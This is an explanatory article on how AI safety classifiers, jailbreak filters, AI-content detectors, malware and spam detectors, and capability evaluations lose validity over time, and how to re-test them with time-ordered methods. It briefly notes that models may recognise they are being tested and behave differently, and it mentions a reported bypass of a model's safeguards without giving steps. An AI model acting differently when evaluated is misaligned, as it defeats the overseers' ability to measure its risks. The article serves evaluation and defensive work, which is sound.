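# How quickly safety classifiers and AI evaluations go stale, and when to re-test them

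## What goes stale, and why

A safety classifier is a program that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, or as machine-made or human-made. Spam filters and malware detectors are the oldest kinds. Newer ones include detectors of AI-generated images and text, and the filters that AI companies place around chatbots to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Some of these evaluations test dangerous tasks, and developers treat a model's failure at them as evidence that it is safe to release.

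People usually validate a safety classifier or evaluation once and then rely on it for months or years. It is stale when its last validation no longer supports the claim it is used to make. A classifier can go stale even if its code and settings stay the same, because the material it labels now differs from the material it was tested on. This change is usually called distribution shift, or drift. Re-certification means repeating the validation, then renewing or withdrawing the claim.

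For a classifier, the claim tends to look like "this filter misses under 1% of attacks". Anthropic made such a claim in June 2026. Within three days of the release of its model Claude Fable 5, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers describing a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier and stated in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, not ones that nobody had reported yet.

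In a capability evaluation, rule-out evidence is a test result that supports the claim "this model cannot do X". In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the company's judgment, held "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts a team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Claims of this form are hard to make with certainty. One success is enough to prove that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with other prompts or tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that inability is difficult to prove with confidence, because performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt.

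### Error rates and thresholds

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system flags the item. Suppose that a chatbot receives 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless prompts in a day. The detection rate is the share of the harmful prompts that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through, so the two always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of the harmless prompts that it flags. With invented but realistic numbers, one classifier at three thresholds might perform like this:

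| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Detection rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 5,000 | 99% | 1% | 5% |
| Middle | 950 | 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| High | 800 | 100 | 80% | 20% | 0.1% |

An operator can achieve a 1% miss rate by lowering the threshold, but the filter will then wrongly flag 5,000 prompts a day. A miss rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. Accuracy is no substitute, since a filter that flags nothing is still right about 100,000 of the 101,000 prompts, or 99%. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, the computer scientist Tom Fawcett rejected accuracy for another reason, which is that losing a legitimate message usually does far more damage than letting an advertisement into the inbox.

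Published figures for jailbreak filters show the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filters on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. With the filters, the model refused over 95% of the attempts, up from 14%, and its refusals of the company's real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of paid attempts to break it, but its refusal rate was much higher. In a follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then counted the attacks that got through. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Some of the flagged traffic may have been harmful, so this figure is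 a rough ceiling on the false alarm rate.

Operators also change what a classifier blocks after launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it preferred many false alarms to a few dangerous misses. Two months later, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content. This check was necessary because a miss rate measured on the launch version would not apply to the retrained one.

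### Causes of staleness

Spam is the clearest example of attackers changing their methods. Early spam had predictable subject lines, and mail programs could discard it by its headers. When filters began to scan the message body for telltale words, senders inserted punctuation or invisible formatting code into those words, so that a person could still read them but a filter could not match them. Some filters then removed the insertions and treated them as further evidence of spam. Senders also padded their messages with ordinary English to mislead filters that rely on word statistics. Fawcett expected this to continue indefinitely, because senders have a strong interest in making spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail.

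A detector of AI-generated images can fail when people switch to a newer public image generator, even if they make no effort to evade detection. Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, trained five detectors on artwork from two older generators, then tested them on 10,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator with a different architecture. The detectors classified many of the new pictures as human work. False alarms on human art stayed low, so an operator who relies on complaints from wrongly accused artists would not notice the failure.

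*AIGI-26* (2026) tested 15 published detectors on images from recent generators. Most were right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, and three flagged at most 0.2% of the generated images. The detectors' scores barely distinguished real images from generated ones, so lowering the threshold for flagging an image would not have fixed this.

A classifier can go stale because the model it protects changes. Chatbots that once took only text now take images, and some models steer robots from a camera feed. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested the filter Llama Guard 3 at the planning stage, with text alone and with the camera image added. Adding the image raised the share of attacks that got through from 44.42% to 66.11% and lowered the false alarm rate from 21.67% to 11.71%, as if someone had raised the filter's threshold. An operator who had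 figures only for text would have underestimated the missed attacks and overestimated the false alarms. Some developers have responded by building filters for every input type at once, such as *OmniGuard* (2025), which covers text, images, video and audio.

New model abilities matter as well as new inputs, because a harmful request that the classifier misses does more damage when the model is more capable. Anthropic cited Fable 5.1's improved cybersecurity skills as its reason for giving the model a wider safety margin, which means the classifiers block more requests that are probably innocent.

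Capability evaluations go stale when models score too high for the tests to measure further progress, which is known as saturation. Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of about 100% on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, when the model had thirty tries at each. The company concluded that it could no longer use its cybersecurity tests to track progress. The model had also roughly reached the scores above which Anthropic could no longer rule out, from benchmarks alone, that it could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic still ruled this out, but on softer evidence, mainly qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 of its own staff.

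A public test can also become contaminated, which means that its questions and answers have circulated online and ended up in training data. The test then measures memory instead of reasoning. Anthropic suspected that contamination contributed to a score of 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), this has already confounded some evaluation procedures.

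### Changed inputs and changed labels

For classifiers, the theory of drift gives a more exact account. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, starts from Bayes' rule. Write c for the class of an item (harmful, say) and X for its observable features. Then

p(c | X) = P(c) · p(X | c) / p(X)

A classifier tries to estimate p(c | X), the probability that an item with features X belongs to class c, in this case harmful or harmless. Drift can occur in P(c), the share of items that are harmful; in p(X | c), what harmful or harmless items look like; or in p(c | X) itself, how likely an item with given features is to be harmful.

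A change in P(c) doesn't affect the detection or false alarm rates, but it can make the flags less useful to the people who work with them. At the middle threshold in the table, about half of the flagged prompts are harmful (950 of 1,950). If harmful prompts fall from 1,000 a day to 100, the same classifier flags 95 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags are false. Changes this large do happen. Fawcett combined one man's spam archive with his own saved mail, both from 2002, and estimated that spam's share of weekly mail ranged from about 67% to 99%.

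Žliobaitė saw little practical use in separating the other two, because the formula ties them together. For example, the word "nigeria" was a weak sign of spam before the wave of letters offering a share of a Nigerian bank account, and a strong sign during it. The probability attached to the word changed even though the definition of spam stayed the same.

The upkeep of a safety classifier depends partly on whether its rules have changed. If only the inputs change, the old test items are still labelled correctly, and the operator needs to add new items. If the definition of harm changes, some of the old labels become wrong. For example, Fable 5 launched with classifiers that blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic decided to allow such requests in Fable 5.1. A test set labelled under the older rule would count a miss each time the classifier correctly allowed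 one of these requests. Adding more data labelled under that rule would make the measured miss rate more precise but still wrong, so the operator needs to relabel the affected items.

### Stale or never valid

Some tests fail a fresh check because they never had construct validity, meaning they never measured what they were supposed to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Tests of the same quality should rank models more similarly than tests of different qualities do. BBQ-accuracy, which its makers present as a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests, so it may be measuring reasoning. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a commercial model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no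 validated standard to compare against, so a weak correlation between two bias tests could also mean that both are sound but define bias differently.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from the research literature. About half of the articles discussed their benchmark's validity, and nearly all had at least one weakness.

The card for Mythos 5.1 contains an example of each failure. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that slip past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Models can still score much higher on this test, since Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but the company increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a risk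 threshold. The company declared the result inconclusive, both because the test appeared saturated, and therefore stale, and because it measures success against simulated people, a weakness it had from the start.

A stale instrument was once good enough, and harder questions or newer data may make it so again. Repeating a test that was never valid only produces the same misleading number. You can tell the two apart by checking whether the original validation supported the claim as broadly as people now make it, since an instrument can be valid for a narrow claim but not for a broad one. *SciFigDetect* (2026) trained an image detector named Effort on scientific figures from one generator, Nano Banana. The detector scored 97.57% on figures from that generator but 28.40% on figures from a GPT image model. It was valid for detecting Nano Banana figures but had never been valid for detecting AI-generated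 figures in general.

### Time, releases or distance

When to re-test depends on whether validity runs out with calendar time, with the number of model releases, or with distance from the data last validated on. The Effort detector's result points to distance, because the detector did not age between its two scores but was tested on figures unlike those it had learned from. Distance is also the hardest of the three to observe, since an operator needs fresh samples, often with labels, to know how far the data have moved. Calendar time takes no effort to track. Most releases are public, but someone has to judge which of them begin a new model generation, meaning a substantial change in a developer's line of models, and which are minor versions.

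How well time or releases approximate distance depends on how the change happens. Žliobaitė distinguishes sudden drift, where one source of data replaces another, from gradual drift, where the old source fades as the new one grows, and from small steps that become visible only over a long period. Old patterns can also return. Spam mixes several of these. In the 2002 archive, some words recurred all year, "christmas" surged near the end, and the vocabulary of the Nigerian letters spiked in a single week. For AI systems, *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence that would last for years in traditional fields may be obsolete within months or even weeks, and that it often decays in jumps. Testing at fixed intervals limits how far an instrument can slip unnoticed if the decay is gradual. But if it comes in jumps, a new generator can appear the day after a detector passes its annual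 check, and the detector will stay certified for another 364 days.

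## How to measure decay over time

A time-ordered test, in which all the training data are older than all the test data, can show whether a classifier decays gradually or in jumps. The operator has to test on several successive periods, because a single test on recent data may show that the miss rate has risen but not when. The procedure has six steps:

1. Put a date on every item. A single snapshot cannot show drift however one splits it, as *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, and most security benchmarks have no usable dates.
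2. Train the classifier only on items from before a cutoff date.
3. Divide the later items into windows, such as months, and test on each window separately.
4. In every window, keep harmful and harmless items in the proportions that the classifier meets in use.
5. Choose a threshold at which the classifier flags a fixed share of harmless items, such as 1%. These items should not come from the training data.
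6. Plot the miss rate for each window, with the actual false alarm rate beside it.

Test items can be hard to date. Android apps can carry a build date, but *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can alter it and that developer tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Old malware also reappears years later, so its build date would put it in the wrong time window. The paper recommends using the date an app entered the store, since that reflects what a scanner would have encountered at the time. For a chatbot's filter, the equivalent is the date the prompt arrived.

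Windows can be defined by releases instead of calendar dates. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses a benchmark in which each window adds four new image generators. Very broad windows are less useful because they can show that decay occurs but not when a sudden drop happened. For example, *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware, compares a test set from the training period with one from 2016–2017 and one from 2018–2025.

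The threshold can be set as Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) did in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They trained detectors to recognise scientific abstracts that a language model had rewritten, and set each threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts from papers that no detector had trained on. In a live system, harmless items also change over time, so a fixed threshold may no longer flag 1% of them in later windows. Part of any change in the miss rate then comes from the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Resetting the threshold in each window to restore the 1% false alarm rate removes that part.

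### TESSERACT's three constraints

The usual rules for time-ordered tests of malware detectors come from Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, and recent work such as McFadden, Foley and colleagues' *DRMD* (2025) still follows them. There are three:

- **C1:** every training item is older than every test item.
- **C2:** within each test window, the harmful and harmless items come from the same period.
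- **C3:** the share of harmful items in the test matches their share in use, which for Android malware they put at about 10%.

To find out what happens when researchers break these rules, Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016 and re-tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They scored them by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

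F1 = 2 · precision · detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table compares F1 with each constraint kept and broken.

| Constraint | DREBIN, kept | DREBIN, broken | MaMaDroid, kept | MaMaDroid, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| C2 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| C3 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.96 |

They broke C1 with ten-fold cross-validation, the standard method in much of machine learning. It shuffles the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Malware comes in families of close variants, so shuffling puts some members of almost every family into the training data, but a detector in use also encounters families that did not exist when it was trained.

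If the malware and the harmless apps come from different periods, which breaks C2, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. For example, it might rely on Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. But breaking C2 can also lower a score. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Breaking C2 lowered DREBIN's F1 from 0.47 to 0.30 and barely changed that of DeepDrebin, a neural network. Shuffling again raised F1, from 0.47 to 0.85 for DREBIN and from 0.36 to 0.84 for DeepDrebin.

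The C3 row compares tests with 10% and 90% malware, for detectors whose training data were 90% malware. When the training data had a realistic 10%, raising the test's share of malware from 10% to 90% increased F1 by only 0.04 for DREBIN and 0.01 for MaMaDroid. Those detectors missed so much malware that better precision could not raise F1 much. The 10% figure is uncertain. The estimates available to Pendlebury and colleagues ran from 6% to 18.8%, and Chow and colleagues caution that it may be out of date.

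### Area Under Time

To compare detectors by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced Area Under Time (AUT), the area under the curve of performance plotted against time:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})] / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

Here N is the number of windows and f(x_k) is the score in window k, usually F1. The formula averages the scores in each pair of neighbouring windows, then averages the results. For monthly F1 scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the three pairs average 0.925, 0.85 and 0.75, so AUT is 2.525 / 3, or about 0.84.

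A detector that scored 0.95 for three months and then fell to 0.30 would have the same AUT, since its pairs average 0.95, 0.95 and 0.625. The formula also gives the first and last windows half the weight of the others, although the last window matters most to someone deciding whether to keep using the detector. AUT can obscure decay in real data too. In tests by Kan and colleagues, DREBIN's AUT was 0.50 over 48 months, but 0.75 over the first three months and 0.14 over the last three. They now let users compute AUT over shorter periods.

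*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) adds a measure of the trend, the Theil–Sen slope, which is the median of the slopes between every pair of months. It shows when a detector is good on average but declining steadily. Because a median ignores outliers, the slope can miss a late collapse. For example, eleven months at 0.95 followed by one at 0.30 have a slope of zero, so the plot is still needed alongside both numbers.

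### Smooth decline and sudden steps

One way to describe a smooth decline is by its half-life h, the time in which the detection rate D falls by half:

D(t) = D(0) · 2^(−t/h)

An operator who trusts this model can estimate h from past tests and forecast when the detection rate will become unacceptable. In a step model, the detection rate stays level between releases and drops when a particular new AI model or generator comes into use. The forecast then depends on which releases cause a drop, and time matters only because it brings more releases.

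Suppose a detector catches 96% of AI-written text at launch and 95% six months later. In month seven everyone switches to a newly released generation of models, and the detector catches 24% from then on. The table shows what an operator would infer from a half-life fitted to two of these measurements.

| Month | Actual detection rate | Half-life fitted to months 0 and 6 | Half-life fitted to months 0 and 12 |
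|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 96% | 95% | 68% |
| 6 | 95% | 95% | 48% |
| 9 | 24% | 94% | 34% |
| 12 | 24% | 94% | 24% |

The first fit gives a half-life of about 33 years, so the operator sees no reason to test again soon. The second gives a half-life of six months, so the operator might decide to retrain every three months. Retraining in months three and six would have gained almost nothing, and the detector would still have failed from month seven until the next retraining in month nine.

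Both shapes occur in practice. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* paired four kinds of model with 32 datasets and found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations, some gradual and some "explosive". Nakajima and Mizuno found that detection losses came at a few releases and did not build up with age. Performance can also recover, which neither shape includes. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested a frozen detector of code changes written by AI agents, using AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen agent-written change higher than a human one. For the agent Copilot, AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August with no retraining. AUC also dipped in the same months for detectors trained on more recent data, which suggests that the incoming code had changed temporarily.

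It is best to plot the results for each time window and mark model releases before fitting a curve. Even then, release dates can mislead. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer text generators, with its F1 rising by 0.109 per year of release date, probably because its training data contained few texts from the small, older models in the test.

### Four maintenance conditions

How fast a detector decays depends on how its operator maintains it, so a test should simulate more than one maintenance policy. Nakajima and Mizuno define four. The table shows how each applies when a developer has released versions 1 to 4 of a model and the detector has to recognise text from version 4.

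| Condition | Training data | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | Version 4 | An ideal, with full access to the version in use |
| Past and current versions | Versions 1–4 | The operator retrains as soon as a version appears |
| Past versions only | Versions 1–3 | Version 4 is in use before anyone has training data from it |
| Frozen | Version 1 | The operator never updates the detector |

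If the detector trained on the current version also misses the new text, the text is hard to detect and retraining will not help much. If it catches the text but the detector trained on past versions does not, the new version is unfamiliar, and the gap will last until the operator retrains. Comparing the past-versions detector with the frozen one shows how much earlier updates still help. Nakajima and Mizuno trained all their detectors on the same number of texts, so differences in the amount of data could not explain the results.

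### Common errors

A single split by date can mislead, though random splits are the better-known error. Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on each year of one dataset and tested it on the next year. DREBIN's AUT ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the year, and another detector, MalScan, beat it on one of the four splits but clearly lost on the other three. They recommend moving the cutoff forward through the data and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the results. They also surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found that researchers had evaluated only seven on more than one split.

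Training on labels that were assigned later can inflate a detector's test results, even when the files are kept in date order. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) studied 1.1 million files sent to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through dozens of antivirus scanners. Among files scanned more than once, 29.6% were flagged as malware by at least five more scanners at the last scan than at the first. When trained on the labels available at the time, their detector caught 72% of malware at a 0.5% false alarm rate. When trained on labels obtained months later, it appeared to catch 91%. Also shuffling the files, instead of keeping them in date order, added only about one more point, probably because the detector was retrained every week and its training data was never much older than its test data.

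Training labels should therefore be the ones that existed at the cutoff date. Test labels should be as mature as possible, so the newest windows need rescoring once their labels settle. Pendlebury and colleagues allowed about a year for labels to settle, but they used settled labels for training too, so even their realistic scores may be somewhat high.

F1 can change even when the classifier has not, because precision falls as harmful items become rarer. At the middle threshold in the earlier chatbot example, F1 would drop from 0.64 to 0.16 if harmful prompts fell from 1,000 a day to 100. The miss rate would stay at 5%, so the procedure plots that instead of F1. Estimating how many flags will be false still requires a realistic proportion of harmful items.

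The most recent windows often have too few samples. Pendlebury and colleagues aim for at least 1,000 apps per window, but at 10% malware, only about 100 of those are malicious. If a detector misses five of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. With 50 misses in 1,000 malicious apps, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. One month in a dataset that Chow and colleagues examined had only 75 apps, and leaving it out raised a detector's average AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

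Shorter windows make this problem worse. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) tested whether drift measures could predict the change in accuracy in the next window. The correlations were modest with two-month windows, around 0.2 for one group of measures, and at most 0.109 with two-week windows. The paper attributes the weaker correlations to malware drifting gradually, though noise in the smaller samples could also weaken them. An operator with sparse data can merge neighbouring windows, but should not merge across a major release, because the average would hide a drop that began there.

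## Spam filters and malware detectors

The oldest malware detectors rely on signatures. An analyst examines a malicious file and records something that identifies it, and the antivirus program checks every file it scans for a match. The simplest signature is a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. Changing one byte gives a different hash, so a hash matches only exact copies. A more flexible signature is a sequence of bytes from the malicious part of the code, with gaps where variants differ. It can catch a family of programs as long as their authors keep reusing that code.

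A malware signature always matches the file it came from, but it goes stale as that file becomes a smaller share of the malware in circulation. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million files a day, so vendors have to add signatures constantly.

The testing organisation AV-Comparatives used to measure how much a product depended on those updates. In its "retrospective" tests, it stopped updating antivirus products and ran them on malware from the following days or weeks. The products had no exact signatures for these files, so they could only catch files that matched a broader signature or a general rule about suspicious code. The results would be a poor guide to current products, many of which look files up on the vendor's servers during a scan.

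Detectors based on machine learning should need fewer updates, because they learn what malicious files have in common instead of storing a record of each one. The best evidence on how long these detectors stay accurate without updates comes from Android malware.

### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

The *LAMDA* collection holds 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015, and about 37% of them are malicious. It describes each app by about 4,600 DREBIN-style yes-or-no features, such as the permissions the app requests, the sensitive system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. The researchers trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, held out the last month of each of those years for a first test, and did not update the detectors afterwards. The table shows the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

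| Test period | F1 | Miss rate | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.975 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 0.595 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
| 2018–2025 | 0.472 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.78 |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. In the last period, the four detectors missed between 64% and 70% of the malware.

False alarms did not rise along with the misses, and for LightGBM they fell by half. As with the art detectors described earlier, an operator who waited for complaints about wrongly blocked apps would have noticed nothing. *LAMDA* suggests that harmless apps change less than malware does, but Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 state than malware had. Another possible explanation is that the detector learned the features of malware from 2013 and 2014 and labels any app without them as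 harmless. New harmless apps would then cause few false alarms however much they changed, and new malware would get through.

Lowering the threshold would have caught only some of the missed malware. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell from almost 1 to between 0.7 and 0.8, so the detector had also become worse at ranking malware above harmless apps.

Using fewer features may have slowed the decay slightly. With only the roughly 900 features that varied most among the training apps, LightGBM missed 46.0% of the malware from 2016–2017 instead of 50.5%. But its false alarm rate in those years was 5.9% instead of 1.9%, so some or all of this gain may come from trading more false alarms for fewer misses.

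### A drop between 2016 and 2017

The averages in the table hide large differences between years. The miss rate for 2016–2017 has a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. With only two years in the period, that implies a miss rate of roughly 20–30% in one year and 70–80% in the other. The worse year was 2017, since the yearly F1 scores fell sharply from 2016 to 2017. They recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and fell sharply again from 2023 to 2024.

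Changes in the mix of malware families may explain much of this pattern. Kamol and colleagues drew their apps from the same archive, AndroZoo, and counted the largest families in each year. Three of these families (dowgin, kuguo and gappusin) were common when the detectors were trained. The table shows their combined share of each year's malware, calculated from those counts.

| Year | Share of malware from the three families |
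|---|---|
| 2013 | 40% |
| 2014 | 43% |
| 2016 | 26% |
| 2017 | 0.2% |
| 2018 | 0.1% |
| 2019 | 5% |
| 2020 | 4% |
| 2021 | 1% |
| 2022 | 4% |
| 2023 | 2% |
| 2024 | 0% |

The three families almost disappeared in the year the detectors failed, came back in small numbers when F1 recovered, and disappeared when it fell again. A family called dnotua grew from two apps in the 2013 data to 35 in 2016 and 3,547 in 2017. A 5% share is too small to explain the recovery alone, but other old families also returned, such as smsreg, which went from 142 apps in 2018 to 5,069 in 2019.

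It would be unusual for several unrelated malware families to vanish for two years and then return together. The archive may have collected its apps from different places in 2017 and 2018, in which case some of the drop comes from the sampling and not from changes in the malware. An operator can face the same problem when users start downloading from a different store, because the detector then has to classify different apps.

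This drop was more abrupt than gradual, but no public release marked its date. A company that screens AI-written text can see when a new language model comes out. Malware authors don't announce new families, so the operator of a malware detector learns of a change only by sampling what arrives.

The pattern is different in API Graph, an older collection of apps from 2012 to 2018. *LAMDA* trained the same detectors on API Graph's 2012 apps. LightGBM missed 22.4% of the malware from 2013, 47.7% from 2014 and 45.0% from 2015–2018. Most of the measured loss came by 2014, and the detector then held steady for four years. A half-life of about 21 months, fitted to the first two results, would predict an average detection rate of about 21% for 2015–2018, but the actual rate was 55%.

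### Labels and class balance

*LAMDA* labels an app malicious if at least four of the antivirus scanners on VirusTotal flag it and harmless if none do, and it excludes apps flagged by one to three. Some of the scan results later changed. Scanners no longer flag 5.2% of the malicious apps from 2017 and 3.2% of those from 2018, compared with under 1% in every other year. Including those, about 53% of the malicious apps from 2017 have lost at least some of their flags. The labels are therefore least reliable for 2017, when the detectors seemed to fail, and some of the apps labeled malicious that they missed may have been harmless.

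Doubtful labels cannot explain most of the drop, though. The researchers repeated the experiment once for each vote count from four to thirteen, keeping only the malware with exactly that many votes. With thirteen votes, where the scanners agree most, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.21 in 2016–2017 and was 0.23 in 2018–2025. With four votes, it fell from 0.85 to 0.24 and then 0.13 in the same two periods.

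The ratio of malicious to harmless apps also changes from year to year, which makes the F1 scores hard to compare. The researchers aimed for 50,000 of each per year, a much higher share of malware than in real use, and in most years they collected around 40,000 malicious apps. They found only 7,892 for 2023, 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. Even a detector that caught all 23 would have an F1 of only about 0.07 if it kept its average false alarm rate of 1.3%, because it would also flag about 580 of the 44,640 harmless apps from 2025.

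The miss rate avoids that problem, but it is still affected by the small sample. If each year has equal weight in the 2018–2025 average, the 23 apps from 2025 count as much as the 46,355 from 2020, and each 2025 app moves the average miss rate by about half a percentage point. The 64.1% average shows that the detectors missed most later malware, but it is not a good estimate of their miss rate in any one year.

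The count for 2025 is probably also low because labels were not yet final. Kamol and colleagues compiled their data later, using the same four-vote rule, and found 612 malicious apps from that year.

### Runtime and call-graph features

All of these results depend on static features, which a program can read from an app's files without running the app. Malware authors can disguise these features by scrambling the code or repackaging the app. An app's behaviour when it runs is plausibly harder to disguise, so a detector based on behaviour might last longer.

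Kamol and colleagues tested this on 858,859 apps with three descriptions of each. The static features resemble those in *LAMDA*. The runtime features come from running the app in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and include its network traffic, the files it touches and the processes it starts. The call-graph features describe which functions in the code call which others, especially those that lead to sensitive parts of Android. They trained six detectors on each description, using apps from 2013 only. These are LightGBM's F1 scores:

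| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Runtime | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Call graph | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Best combination | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Runtime features started with a lower F1 than static features and lost a larger share of it. Static features were the best single type for all six detectors in 2016–2017 and for four of the six in 2018–2025. For the other two detectors, runtime features did better, by 4 points for a simple neural network and by less than 1 point for a transformer.

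One reason may be that a sandbox records only part of what an app can do. Kamol and colleagues describe recent versions of GodFather, malware that runs a victim's real banking app inside an environment the attacker controls and intercepts what the victim types. A sandbox may record none of this if the target bank's app is missing or the attacker's server sends no command during the test. Call graphs have a different weakness, because harmless and malicious apps both change which functions they call when Android adds or retires system functions. The call-graph features moved further from their 2013 state than the other two types did.

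Combining feature types helped in the later years. LightGBM's F1 for 2018–2025 rose from 0.36 with static features to 0.48 with the best combination, and the transformer's rose from 0.29 to 0.43. But the table reports the best combination for each period, which nobody could have known in 2013. For LightGBM in 2018–2025, the best combination was static features with call graphs. Training a separate detector on each feature type and combining their scores reached only 0.32, worse than static features alone. An operator who compared the options in 2017 would have seen almost no benefit from any of them. The three feature types also agree less as the apps change, so their disagreement may be a warning sign.

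These results do not independently confirm those from *LAMDA*, because the two research teams overlap and both used AndroZoo and VirusTotal. Kamol and colleagues also dropped about 640,000 of their 1.5 million apps because at least one of the three extraction methods failed. Apps built to resist analysis are more likely to cause such failures, so the remaining malware may be easier to detect than the malware a scanner would encounter in practice.

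### Spam in text messages

Recent research on spam drift has concentrated on text messages, partly because researchers have long relied on a small, old collection. The UCI collection, released in 2012, contains 747 spam messages and 4,827 legitimate ones, all in English. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gathered 76,577 spam messages from January 2018 to September 2023 by searching Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo for users who had posted screenshots of spam they had received.

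They report that a model trained on UCI caught 99.03% of spam at first but under 80% of the spam from 2018–2023. Age may not be the only cause of the drop. Only 35% of the Twitter messages were in English, and almost 96% of the Weibo messages were in Chinese, so the model may have struggled with the language as well as with newer kinds of spam. The newer messages were also posted by people annoyed or alarmed enough to share them, so they might differ from the spam in UCI regardless of their date.

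Large language models may hold up better. In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) fine-tuned the open model Mixtral and trained several conventional classifiers on an older spam collection, then tested them all on recent spam. The conventional classifiers got much worse, while Mixtral's performance fell far less, and adding a few labelled examples to its prompt reduced the drop further.

However, the test was not strictly time-ordered. Mixtral came out in December 2023 and had probably learned from web pages much newer than the old spam collection, including warnings about recent scams. Its advantage may come from this newer knowledge rather than from generalising better from old spam. That would still be useful to an operator, but the model's own training date would then matter as well as the date of the spam used for fine-tuning.

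Examples in the prompt can also help a model not trained on spam collections. On a test set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, GPT-4 missed 14.3% of the spam when it had only instructions and 5.0% when the prompt included ten example spam messages. With the examples, its false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to about 0.7%. The test did not separate old messages from new ones, so it does not show how well the method works under drift.

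### A recent result with almost no misses

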